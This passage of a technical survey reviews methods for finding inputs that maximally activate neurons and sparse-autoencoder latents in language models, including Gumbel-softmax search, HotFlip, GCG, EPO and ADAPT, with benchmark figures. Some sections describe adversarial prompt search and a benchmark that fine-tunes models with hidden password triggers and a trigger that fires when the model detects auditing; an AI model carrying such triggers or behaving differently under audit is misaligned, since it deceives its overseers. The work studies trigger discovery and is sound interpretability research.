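In later layers, the search often replaced words with related ones, such as "duties" with "interests", "include" with "reflect" and "sites" with "venues". Even in fairly early layers, it replaced commas, "for" and "and" with seemingly random words. It recovered some other words from every layer, and Bäuerle and Wexler suggest that the model depends more on the exact identity of these words.

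The results are better partly because the target contains more information. A layer of BERT has 768 numbers at each position, so a ten-token sentence provides 7,680 target values, whereas a single neuron provides one. Each value also belongs to a particular position. *GPT, But Backwards* notes that methods with access to the activations at every position can recover the tokens one at a time, which is much easier than finding a whole sentence at once.

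Mixtures also lose their advantage. When the goal is to maximise a neuron, a blend that gives a higher activation than any real word counts as a success. In reconstruction, overshooting the target is as bad as falling short, and there is a real sentence that matches it exactly. The simplest case is a target at the embedding stage itself, where the error at one position is

$$\|pM - t\|^2$$

for the true token's embedding $t$. This is a convex function of the weights $p$, so it has no false valleys in which the search could get stuck. If no mixture of other tokens produces $t$, the only way to reach zero error is to put all the weight on the right token. Each layer of BERT distorts this simple shape further, which fits the finding that later layers were harder to reconstruct.

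Bäuerle and Wexler took the result as a sign that their approach had no major conceptual flaw. It does show that gradients can guide a softened input through BERT to real words. It is weaker evidence about optimising inputs for single neurons, because that task lacks the features that make reconstruction easy.

They also edited the activations before reconstructing the sentence. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of "he" and "she", then shifted the activation at a pronoun's position along the direction the classifier had learned. In one example from the fourth layer, "her" elsewhere in the sentence changed to "his", in line with the shift. Words such as "baseball" did not change, and the results were not fully reproducible.

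*GPT, But Backwards*, a more recent paper on recovering inputs, suggests a way to avoid losing words like "hands". Its algorithm, SODA, uses softmax weights without Gumbel noise, at a low fixed temperature. It tries to match the logits that a model produced for the next token. On a model with 33 million parameters, SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens, compared with 14.1% for PEZ and 11.8% for a method that swaps real tokens.

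The softmax weights alone don't explain this success. Without its other components, SODA recovered 23.4% of the inputs, while a plain search over embeddings recovered 24.6%. The most important of these components was decay, which multiplies every $x_v$ by 0.9 after each step. Without it, recovery fell from 79.5% to 20.0%. Decay halves a token's lead about every seven steps unless the gradient renews it, so an early lead cannot permanently exclude other tokens. SODA also clears the optimiser's memory every 50 steps and restarts from new random weights every 1,500. Without these resets, recovery fell to 44.2%.

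SODA works on larger models too, but only for short inputs. With Qwen-2.5-3B, it recovered 93.8% of three-token inputs, 42.4% of five-token inputs and almost none with eight or more tokens. Adding decay to a search for the input that most activates a neuron would be a simple experiment, but without an exact target, the search might still end on a misleading mixture of tokens.

### Softened tokens in larger models

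Few recent studies of neurons use this method, and no one appears to have published a Gumbel-softmax search for inputs that maximally activate single neurons in a large language model in 2025 or 2026. Thompson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the approach was moderately successful on smaller models and unsuccessful on BERT, and they searched over real tokens instead. The four methods that Cardoso and colleagues later compared on SAE latents also search over real tokens.

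The nearest relative is a method for naming features. Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, optimise a one-word description of a feature, where activation maximisation would optimise an input that activates it. They ask Llama 3 8B whether a given word in a text is an example of a concept, and put a softened token in the place of the concept's name. The search adjusts the weights $p$ until the model's answers match the feature's activations. In place of a falling temperature, Schulz and Fallows add a penalty on the entropy of the weights,

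$$-\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

which is zero when one token has all the weight and largest when all tokens share it equally. A further penalty discourages words that the model would not expect at that point in the question.

Schulz and Fallows tested the method on artificial features they had defined. A feature for animals gave "animal" after about 500 steps, and one for numbers gave "number". For Chinese text, the English word "Chinese" briefly gained weight around step 40, but the search suddenly settled on the Chinese word for "Chinese" at about step 280. For mammals, it settled on the fragment "mamm", and the full word "mammals" never gained much weight even though it is in the vocabulary. A feature for palindromes gave "a", because the model could not recognise palindromes even with the right label. They tuned the settings separately for each feature, and it is unclear whether one set would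 work for all.

Other researchers use softened tokens to improve model performance. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the Gumbel-softmax generally gave worse results than the paper's own training method for writing prompts. The Gumbel-softmax has been more useful in "soft thinking", in which a model reasons by feeding a weighted average of possible next tokens back into itself. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses Gumbel noise to vary this reasoning between attempts, so that reinforcement learning has different attempts to compare. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) optimises reasoning steps made of softened tokens while the model works on a problem, using a temperature but no noise.

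Research on soft thinking also provides evidence on how large models process mixtures. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B mixtures of two tokens with different meanings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. They converted the model's internal state after each layer into word predictions and compared these with the predictions for each token alone. Both tokens influenced the first two or three layers, but after that the predictions increasingly matched those for the heavier token.

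If neurons behave in the same way, a neuron deep in such a model would respond to a mixture much as it responds to the heaviest token in it. Deceptive mixtures might then be less of a problem than in the three-word example. But the gradient would also contain little information about the lighter tokens, which would make it harder for the search to find the best word. Wu and colleagues studied mixtures of a few likely next words in the middle of a text, so their result may not extend to the mixtures of thousands of tokens that annealing starts with.

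## Swapping real tokens with the help of gradients

Token search starts from a sequence of real tokens, replaces one of them, measures the activation and repeats. Because it only tests real tokens, it avoids the misleading mixtures of the softmax search.

A ten-token input to BERT allows 10 × 30,521 = 305,210 single-token swaps, and a search involves many swaps, one after another. Running the model on every possible swap at each step would take far too long, so the search uses the gradient to estimate which ones are worth trying.

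### Estimating every swap at once

Suppose position $i$ holds token $a$, with embedding $t_a$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at that position. Moving the embedding by a very small amount $\delta$ changes the activation by about $g_i \cdot \delta$. The first-order estimate assumes that this stays true all the way to another token $b$:

$$\Delta f \approx g_i \cdot (t_b - t_a).$$

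Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced this estimate and wrote it in terms of one-hot vectors. A swap subtracts 1 from the entry for $a$ and adds 1 to the entry for $b$, so the estimated change is the difference between two entries of the gradient:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ib}} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ia}}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{iv}} = g_i \cdot t_v .$$

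One forward pass and one backward pass give $g_i$ for every position. Multiplying these vectors by the embedding matrix gives an estimate of the change from each of the 305,210 swaps. Finding the exact changes would take a forward pass for each swap.

These gradients avoid the problem that made the softmax search lose the word "hands". Because there is no softmax between $x$ and the embedding, every token gets an estimate, even one that has never appeared in the input.

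The second term, $g_i \cdot t_a$, is the same for every replacement at a given position, so it affects only comparisons between swaps at different positions.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

Suppose a neuron computes $f(e) = e - e^2/4$ from a one-dimensional embedding. The current token is at 0, where the slope is 1, and three tokens could replace it.

| Replacement's embedding | Estimated gain | True gain |
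|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

The estimate ranks the token at 4 first, although moving there gains nothing. It accounts for the slope at the starting point but not the curvature, so its error, $e^2/4$, grows with the square of the distance.

At 4, the slope is −1, so the estimate predicts a gain of 4 for going back to 0. A search that relied only on the estimate would therefore jump between 0 and 4 forever and never try the token at 2, which is the best one.

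Running the model on a short list of candidates solves the problem. If the search tests the two tokens with the highest estimates, it finds an activation of 0 for the token at 4 and 1 for the token at 2, so it keeps the token at 2. The slope there is zero and no other token gives a higher activation, so the search correctly stops there.

In a real model, nearly every swap moves the embedding a long way. The low cosines between "sofa" and most other words in BERT suggest that a typical swap moves it further than its distance from the origin. The function also has far more bends than a parabola, so the estimate can't be accurate over such distances. But a search only needs some of the tokens with high estimates to be good.

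### From HotFlip to greedy coordinate gradient

HotFlip and its best-known successor, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), come from research on adversarial text, meaning inputs that make a model misbehave. For a single change, HotFlip picks the swap with the highest estimated effect. For a series of changes, it uses a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising edited texts after each change. It computes a new gradient for each of these texts and ranks each series by the sum of its estimated effects. A series of $r$ changes takes about $br$ forward and $br$ backward passes. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare this with an exact search, which would need about $brLV$ forward passes for a text of length $L$ and a vocabulary of size $V$.

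*AutoPrompt* (2020) added a check of the gradient's estimates. At one position of the prompt, it uses the gradient to pick the $k$ tokens with the highest estimates. It then runs the model on each of the $k$ new prompts and keeps the best one for the next step. Picking the tokens takes roughly as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, and checking them takes $k$ forward passes.

Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023. Each step again starts with a gradient and a shortlist of $k$ tokens, but now for every position. As Cardoso and colleagues describe it, GCG then generates a batch of candidates by randomly choosing a position and randomly drawing replacements from that position's shortlist. It runs the model on the whole batch and keeps the best candidate, which is why it is called "greedy". "Coordinate" refers to changing one position at a time.

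Drawing at random from the shortlist helps because the token the gradient ranks highest may be like the token at 4 in the example, whose estimate is high only because it is far away. It also lets a search test different swaps if it returns to the same text.

### One round of Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues adapted GCG to find inputs that activate neurons. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), works on a population of prompts instead of one. Each place in the population has its own fluency weight, and EPO scores a prompt by the neuron's activation minus this weight times the prompt's cross-entropy. With a single prompt and a weight of zero, EPO is the same as GCG.

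For their experiments on Pythia-12B, they used eight prompts of 12 tokens each, all random at the start, and fluency weights from 0.1 to 10. One round has four steps:

1. For each of the eight prompts, a backward pass computes the gradient of the score with respect to the one-hot input.
2. At each of the 12 positions, EPO shortlists the 512 tokens with the highest estimates, about 1% of Pythia's vocabulary.
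3. Each prompt produces 32 children. For each child, EPO picks one position at random and replaces its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. The model runs on all 256 children. For each of the eight fluency weights, the child with the highest score takes that place in the population.

The same child can win several places, and EPO performed substantially worse when Thompson and colleagues limited each child to one. As they describe it, the children compete only with each other, not with their parents, so a round can end with a lower activation than it started with.

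The shortlists allow 12 × 512 = 6,144 different swaps for each prompt, and the 32 children cover at most 0.5% of them. A run of 300 rounds scores 76,800 prompts in about 200 seconds. Thompson and colleagues attribute the slow speed to the forward passes, but *ContextBench* found that the backward passes took most of the time and memory in its own runs.

EPO restarts every 30 rounds. It draws a random fluency weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores highest with that weight, and discards the other seven. The population is much worse right afterwards, but within ten rounds it is usually substantially better than before at every level of fluency.

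In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) use a version that fills the empty places with new prompts at each restart. They search for eight-token prompts that make chat models less likely to flatter users or make things up, by pushing the model's activations away from a direction associated with the unwanted behaviour. Their runs use 100 prompts and 1,000 rounds, which takes 100,000 gradient computations, compared with 2,400 in the Pythia experiments.

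The size of the shortlist affects the result, but no one has tuned it systematically for neurons. Thompson and colleagues used 32 tokens per position in their adversarial work. In their rough experience, a short list makes the search converge faster, but on much less fluent prompts. They expect the best design to start with a short list and lengthen it during the run.

"Fluent Dreaming for Language Models" tested EPO on 50 random directions in Pythia's residual stream at each of seven layers. It first measured how strongly 1,024 random prompts aligned with each direction, then expressed EPO's results in standard deviations above that average. EPO reached about 7.5 standard deviations. If the values for random prompts follow a bell curve, random sampling would need about 30 trillion prompts to reach this level. When fluency was ignored, EPO's prompts also aligned more strongly with the directions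 than the best passages from a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile.

This is strong evidence that EPO is better than random sampling, but it doesn't show how much the gradient contributes. A search that made 256 random swaps per round and kept the best would also improve steadily, and Thompson and colleagues didn't test one.

### When no single swap helps

A search that changes one token at a time can also get stuck even when the estimate is accurate. Suppose a neuron's activation depends on the tokens at two positions, each of which can be A or B.

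| First token | Second token | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 |
| A | B | 0 |
| B | A | 0 |
| B | B | 3 |

From A A, swapping either token alone lowers the activation to 0, although changing both would raise it to 3. The search is stuck at a local optimum, and even perfect estimates of each swap wouldn't get it out. Thompson and colleagues expect this problem to be especially common when an important word consists of two tokens. Replacing one of them breaks the word, which makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation.

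*ContextBench* isolates this problem in a test. It fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared in the input. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. It then searched for inputs that raised the probability of wrong answers. EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither found a longer one. If "blooming" alone has no effect on the answers, a search won't favour keeping it until "flower" is also in the input.

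A more gradual target makes the search easier. In another test, the hidden trigger was any sign that someone was auditing the model, and EPO failed when its target was the probability of wrong answers. The experimenters then trained a linear classifier to detect the trigger from the model's activations, and had EPO maximise activation along the classifier's direction. The resulting inputs caused wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. Training the classifier required examples of the trigger, so the method can't discover unknown triggers, but the result suggests that internal targets can guide a search when targets based on output words fail.

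Internal targets still have local optima. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, each time from different random prompts. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 in the worst run to 10.2 in the best. Above an activation of 5, this neuron responds almost only to phrases like "for example", while many unrelated texts produce lower activations. A single unlucky run could therefore miss the neuron's main theme. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO only once on each of six other neurons, so the true maxima may be much higher than the activations they list.

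One solution is to change several tokens at once. *ContextBench* introduces two versions of EPO that do this. One uses GPT-4o to write variations on the current prompts every 50 rounds. The other uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Every 15 rounds, this version keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the target most and keeps each of the others with a probability of 25%. LLaDA then rewrites the rest.

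Counting only reasonably fluent outputs, the version with LLaDA reached a higher activation on SAE latents than plain EPO in 60% of cases and a lower one in 37%, a modest gain. *ContextBench* still lists local optima as a limitation of these methods, even with random restarts.

### How ADAPT searches

Cardoso and colleagues designed their algorithm, ADAPT, to address the same problem. It runs a separate search to choose its starting prompts, takes replacement tokens from two sources, and keeps several groups of prompts apart.

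The search for starting prompts builds on BEAST, an adversarial method that uses no gradients. BEAST generates a prompt from left to right. At each step it extends every prompt in its beam with tokens that are likely under the language model, then keeps the prompts with the highest activation. Each forward pass provides both the activation and the probabilities for the next token.

Adding tokens only at the end doesn't suit SAE latents, because Cardoso and colleagues measure the activation at the last token. In their example, a latent responds only to "foo", so BEAST would have to end each longer prompt with another "foo", producing "foo foo foo", when better words before a single "foo" might raise the activation more. ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle. It begins with 5,000 one-token sequences, runs separate beams for its three groups, and keeps the best prompts of any length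 up to ten tokens.

The main loop then runs for 25 rounds. In each round, ADAPT uses one of two methods to make new candidates, chosen with equal probability. The first is GCG's method, which draws from the 512 tokens with the highest gradient estimates. The second draws from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability at the position being changed. ADAPT makes 32 candidates per prompt and can favour positions near the end, where it measures the latent.

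In rounds where ADAPT draws tokens from the model's predictions, it needs no backward pass, so it uses the saved computation to increase the population from 10 prompts to 20. If a prompt is still shorter than ten tokens in these rounds, ADAPT inserts a token instead of replacing one.

Each group keeps its two best prompts. The remaining places go to the candidates that have improved most on their own group's previous best, and no group may take more than twice its proportional share. A group with a low activation can therefore keep improving even if another group's activation is much higher. EPO has no such protection, so near-copies of a single successful prompt can quickly fill its whole population. ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, but it grows gradually and has little effect in the early rounds.

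The same procedure can look for an input that activates two latents at once. Adding the two activations together would let the search raise one and ignore the other, so Cardoso and colleagues combine them as

$$\big(f_1^{0.1} + f_2^{0.1}\big)^{10}.$$

Activations of 5 and 5 give a score of 5,120, while 10 and 0 give 10. For a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, ADAPT found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. The search didn't work for every pair. If two latents each respond to a different single token, no prompt can activate both at its last position.

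### The benchmark on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, BEAST and EPO on 486 SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. They selected 81 latents from each of six layers so that the latents varied in how often they activate, how many different tokens activate them, and how much of the activation falls on a single token. For each pair of methods, the table shows the percentage of latents on which each method found the higher activation.

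| Pair of methods | First method higher | Second method higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | 84.0% | 12.8% |
| ADAPT and EPO | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| ADAPT and GCG | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| GCG and EPO | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| GCG and BEAST | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| BEAST and EPO | 50.2% | 49.8% |

With 486 latents, ADAPT's lead over GCG is far too large to be due to chance. But GCG found the better input for 144 latents, so a researcher interested in one particular latent has a reason to run both. In each layer, ADAPT's average activation ratio was about as high as every other method's or higher, and human raters found its prompts easier to interpret.

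GCG was the best of the three older methods in the early layers, but BEAST was slightly ahead of it in the last ones. They also tended to fail on different latents, which helps explain why combining them works. Cardoso and colleagues don't test why depth matters. The gradient estimate may be more accurate in early layers because fewer nonlinear steps separate the embedding from the latent.

EPO's poor result should be interpreted more cautiously. In this benchmark it ran for 50 rounds with six prompts and 32 candidates, so it scored at most 9,600 prompts per latent, an eighth of the number in Thompson and colleagues' own experiments. GCG had the same budget but used it to optimise six prompts separately, and the benchmark counted only the best. If a single search finds a latent's pattern one time in five, at least one of six independent searches will find it 74% of the time. EPO uses its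 six prompts to cover different levels of fluency, which is a disadvantage when only activation counts.

*ContextBench* reports the opposite order, with EPO ahead of GCG. Among outputs within a fixed range of fluency, EPO reached a higher activation than GCG on 92.4% of latents, partly because most of GCG's outputs fall outside that range. But across all outputs, EPO still averaged 3.3 times the reference activation from a text corpus, compared with 2.2 times for GCG. The ranking therefore probably depends on the settings as well as on the role of fluency, and neither benchmark shows which method is better in general.

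ADAPT's lead over GCG may also come partly from a larger budget. ADAPT's main loop scores about 12,000 prompts on average, not counting the search for starting prompts. Cardoso and colleagues give one approximate running time of 80 seconds for all methods, so it is hard to tell how they would compare with equal computing time.

### How much the gradient knows

Cardoso and colleagues also tested how well the first-order estimate predicts which swaps raise the activation. For each of 50 latents of varying difficulty, they took the prompts that GCG had passed through in its best and worst runs. For these prompts they generated 64 new candidates from the 1,024 tokens with the highest estimates, and 64 from the language model's predictions. They then checked where the gradient had ranked the swaps that raised the activation.

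Successful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks of the gradient's 1,024-token shortlist. The size of the gains was less even, and the highest ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

The gradient is still useful for finding a promising part of the vocabulary. In a further test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma 2's whole vocabulary of about 256,000, successful swaps were more common among tokens with high estimates. The shortlist contains only the top 0.4% of the vocabulary, and estimates within it may be too similar for their order to matter. Within the shortlist, the gradient is a poor guide to which tokens will help, though a somewhat better guide to which will help a lot.

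The result is also relevant to the length of the shortlist. If the largest gains are near the top, the search should progress faster at first with a short list, as Thompson and colleagues found. And if tokens further down are almost as likely to help, a longer list gives the search more options once it has used up the best ones.

Among the successful candidates from the model's own predictions, however, many had very high gradient estimates and another cluster had some of the lowest in the vocabulary. Most of the tokens in that cluster were punctuation and formatting, which a search using only the gradient would almost never try, even where they help. ADAPT proposes them because it also takes candidates from the model's predictions, which often include a comma or a line break.

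Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient estimate overrates some common tokens and underrates others. Their evidence for underrating is more direct, because they count only swaps that raised the activation. A high estimate for one of those tokens may have been accurate. Showing that the gradient overrates common tokens would require counting how often it ranks them highly when they don't raise the activation.

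The cause of these errors is unknown, but it may be the length of the embeddings. The estimate contains the product $g_i \cdot t_v$, so a token with a long embedding will tend to get an extreme estimate, high or low depending on the angle between the two vectors. A simple test would be to measure the embedding lengths of the tokens at both ends of the ranking.

### Starting prompts and luck

In their last two tests, Cardoso and colleagues examined how consistent GCG was. They selected 50 latents from the last three layers, favouring those that had been difficult for GCG. They also picked two of the six starting prompts from the main benchmark. One was a text written by the language model, which had led to the highest activations on average, and the other was a string of random tokens, which had led to the lowest. They then ran GCG three times from each prompt.

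Runs from the same prompt often produced different results because GCG draws its candidates at random. The median gap in activation between the best and worst run was 0.20 times the latent's highest activation in the text corpus.

The starting prompt also mattered. The text written by the model led to a higher activation than the random tokens in 62% of comparisons. This is a fairly small advantage, given that the experiment compared the best of six prompts with the worst. It used only one prompt of each kind, so it is weak evidence that generated text is a better starting point in general. The tests covered only GCG, so it is unclear how much ADAPT's results vary from run to run.

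Some researchers choose the starting prompt by hand. Saini and colleagues compared starting from random tokens with starting from short phrases related to the behaviour they wanted to change, such as "Please answer honestly" for a model that flatters its users. Random tokens tended to produce fragmented or incoherent prompts, while the phrases led to more fluent prompts that were nearly as effective.

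Starting from a hand-picked phrase works well when the goal is a usable prompt. If the neuron's role is unknown, however, that phrase could keep the search close to the researcher's first guess, because each swap changes only one token. If searches from several unrelated prompts arrive at the same pattern, the pattern is much less likely to depend on the starting prompt.

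## What the restriction to words, and to fluent words, favours

A token search always returns text that a person can read, but it finds some kinds of text much more easily than others, so its results reflect both the neuron and the way the search moves. The best-documented example is neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, a hidden unit on which Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times.

### A neuron that responds to "for example"

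Each prompt had 12 tokens. The table shows only the endings of ten of the published prompts, but the cross-entropy is for the whole prompt. Ordinary 12-token passages from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

| End of the prompt | Cross-entropy per token | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Exsample | 3.89 | 5.04 |
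| (i.e | 4.95 | 5.37 |
| (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| for EX'd example | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| example f.ie. | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| example, | 8.16 | 10.16 |
| (* ejemplo | 9.66 | 7.64 |

A corpus search would find several of these. "For example" and "i.e." are common in English, and "ejemplo" is the ordinary Spanish word for "example". The neuron also responds to "exmaple", but misspellings are rarer, and Thompson and colleagues note that finding this one would require scanning a large dataset. Combinations such as "example f.ie." are rarer still. In an online summary of their work, they say that the model has probably never seen this phrase in training, so a scan of similar text would almost certainly miss it.

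They suggest that these combinations of cues arise because the neuron detects several phrases, and including more of them raises its activation. The published prompts don't isolate this effect, because the words before the final phrase also change. "So for example" appears twice in the table, with an activation of 7.34 after a readable instruction about programming a frequency and 10.13 after "Longlowball in percent apart used number". That difference of 2.8, due to the earlier words, is larger than the one between "(i.e" and "example f.ie.". The two strongest prompts don't combine several cues. Testing each phrase in the same sentence would show how much combining them adds.

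The earlier words may be informative. Of the 14 prompts that Thompson and colleagues list, half open a bracket shortly before the phrase and three mention a percentage. Others mention a price, a column or a phone number. Perhaps the neuron responds most when the text is about to give an example of a value, such as something to enter in a form. Fourteen hand-picked prompts can't establish this, but it would be easy to test.

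A search for the maximum reveals little about activations below 5, where the theme disappears, because it discards a prompt with an activation of 4 as soon as it finds one with 6. Failed runs are more useful for studying these low activations, since runs that get stuck in different places provide at least some variety.

Not every neuron has a clear theme, even in the prompts that activate it most strongly. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, these prompts contain words for components ("modules", "subsystem"), list markers such as "1:" and the word "depending". EPO found prompts with higher activations than the best corpus passage, which reached 4.6, but Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does.

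### One strong token among many fillers

The most detailed evidence about which tokens matter comes from prompts optimised for a model's output rather than for a neuron. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find strange prompts that make a model continue as it would after a given natural prompt. They then removed one token at a time and measured how much the predicted continuations changed.

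Usually one token in an optimised prompt mattered far more than the others. In a small model trained on children's stories, one optimised prompt is a string of words such as "Bee", "Squeak" and "Bananas" that ends in "dancers" and a full stop. Removing the full stop changed the output by 16.2 on the paper's scale, removing "Bee" by 2.8, and removing "dancers" by 0.7. The natural sentence that this prompt imitates also depends mostly on its full stop, whose removal changed the output by 14.8. One token therefore dominates partly because of the model itself, which makes its prediction at the last position.

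Optimised prompts contain more tokens that are rare in the training data than natural prompts do, and they use the vocabulary more evenly. On a scale where 1 means all tokens are equally common, optimised prompts for Pythia-1.4B scored 0.93 and natural ones 0.80. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the model may have had too little training on rare tokens, which could give these tokens a stronger signal during the search.

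Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined 208 ten-token prompts, each of which makes Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. They first deleted every token they could without changing the continuation. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, and removed roughly a fifth of all the tokens. Then they tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile. Half of the tokens had at most 15 substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, but the average was 303. In some positions, deleting the token changes the continuation, but replacing it with any of hundreds of unrelated tokens does not. Rakotonirina and colleagues call the tokens in these positions fillers.

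Other tokens work as keywords and have only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning. For example, "Irish" can replace "Ireland", and "Iran" can replace "Tehran". The last token is the hardest to replace. One prompt for the continuation "attack the body's own tissues" contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among other fragments and ends in "they". The keywords supply the topic, and grammar matters only where the prompt meets the continuation. Most adjacent token pairs inside the prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pair that spans the boundary is about as common as pairs in natural text. The inputs Poerner and colleagues found for Imaginet's "umbrella" unit have the same structure, with jumbled words followed by "under an".

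No one appears to have repeated these deletion and replacement tests on a large set of prompts for neurons, though this would only require measuring the activation after each change. Thompson and colleagues did something similar for a few prompts, trying 32 replacements at each position. Their neuron in layer 2 depended mainly on tokens near the end, but those in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier words. The last token is therefore less dominant for some neurons than for a model's output. Prompts for neurons probably contain fillers too, because a fixed-length search has to fill every position.

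Swapping one token at a time makes the concentration on a few tokens worse. Suppose one token gives an activation of 4, while a formal style gives 10, but only once most of the words are formal. The search soon finds the single token. Reaching the formal style would then take several swaps that don't raise the activation, so the search usually keeps the single token. Scoring a text only by its highest activation can have the same effect, because a latent that stays active over a whole paragraph scores no higher for its activation at the other positions.

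### Stacked cues and shortcuts

A fixed length also discourages grammatical text, because each "the" or "is" takes up a place that another cue could fill. For example, the prompt "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or" gives neuron 3 in layer 17 of Pythia an activation of 3.03. The strongest prompt in the same run, "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA", gives 3.62. The CW, ABC and USA are American television networks, and *24* is a television series. Both prompts suggest that the neuron has something to do with television, but the one that drops the grammar and lists names activates it about a fifth more strongly.

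The easiest way to make a model predict a word is often to include that word in the prompt. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that make Pythia predict a given word, the search often just repeated the word several times, so they rejected every prompt that contained it in any form. With "dog" excluded, the search found prompts containing "canine" and the French word "animaux".

*ContextBench* measured how common this shortcut is in a task where the search rewrites one sentence of a short story to change the model's next word. EPO and GCG each inserted the target word in eight of 20 sampled stories. EPO also found stranger solutions. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target was "rash" in the sense of "hasty", but EPO inserted a mention of shingles, which made the medical sense more likely. In another story, it added "however" after a sentence about new locks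 and an alarm, so that the model predicted "vulnerable" instead of "secure".

Saini and colleagues saw the same thing in their search for prompts that make chat models flatter users less. In their test questions, the flattering answer often had the label A, and some of the optimised prompts contained a "b". They attribute this to induction heads, attention heads that copy patterns from earlier in the text.

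Whether such a shortcut is a flaw depends on the target. A prompt that repeats "dog" doesn't show what else leads a model to say "dog". But if a neuron responds to a word's spelling rather than its meaning, a prompt that repeats the word is an accurate description of the neuron. *ContextBench* makes this point about SAE latents and reports a manual inspection of the outputs to separate informative shortcuts from useless ones.

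### The cost of an unlikely word

Written out for a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens and a neuron with activation $f(t)$, EPO's score is

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The second term is the fluency penalty. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B itself to compute $p$, but they report that larger models lead to prompts that are easier to understand.

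The formula penalises each unlikely word. If a search replaces a token of probability 1/10 with one of probability 1/10,000, the sum falls by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. With 12 tokens and $\lambda = 1$, this lowers the score by 0.58, so the swap improves the score overall only if it raises the activation by more than that. The activation would have to rise by more than 5.8 with $\lambda = 10$, and by more than 0.06 with $\lambda = 0.1$.

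The actual penalty for changing a token also depends on the tokens after it, which matters for two-token words. Suppose the second half of a word has a probability of 0.9 after the first half. If the search changes only the first half, the probability of the old second half may fall to 1/100,000. With $\lambda = 1$, this alone adds 0.95 to the penalty, even if the new first half would lead to a better word once the second half changed too. A penalised search therefore favours single-token words and tends to keep multi-token words already in the prompt. GCG's failure to find the multi-token passwords in *ContextBench* shows that swaps can have difficulty with such words even without a penalty.

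No single value of $\lambda$ suits every neuron, so EPO uses several at once and produces a trade-off curve. The curve contains every prompt for which the search found no other that is both more fluent and more activating. This is the curve for neuron 2 in layer 12, with fluency given as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the cross-entropy:

| Prompt | Perplexity | Activation |
|---|---|---|
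| KESTON has not escaped entirely un | 57 | 4.61 |
| HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un | 85 | 4.95 |
| MORESTON but has not escaped entirely un | 106 | 5.11 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un | 642 | 6.00 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest on was not entirely escaped un | 1,297 | 6.32 |
| WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 5,928 | 6.75 |
| WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 14,559 | 6.78 |

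If these were the only candidates, a weight of 1 would select the KESTON prompt, 0.6 the MORESTON prompt, and 0.1 the WESTINGTON prompt. Perplexity rises about 250-fold from top to bottom, but activation rises by only 47%.

The curve is more useful than any single prompt on it because it shows what the prompts have in common. All seven contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely", and all end in "un", presumably the start of "unscathed". Someone who saw only the last prompt would not know whether "ration" and "hardware" were also needed, but the more fluent prompts show that they are not.

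Other neurons lose more activation when the text has to be fluent. For each of the six neurons with a single run, Thompson and colleagues list the best prompt with a perplexity below 100. These prompts reach 73% and 84% of the highest activation in the run for the neurons in layers 12 and 17, but 39% for the one in layer 2 and only 6% for the one in layer 7.

The low figure for layer 7 depends heavily on the cut-off. The best prompt with a perplexity below 100 contains "The reason why Dadaab was created, and the" and gives an activation of 0.22. The next prompt on the curve has a perplexity of about 112 and gives 1.98, nine times as much. So a strict limit can leave a researcher with a fluent sentence that barely activates the neuron, and they would notice this only by looking at the rest of the curve.

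### Fluent prompts against a corpus scan

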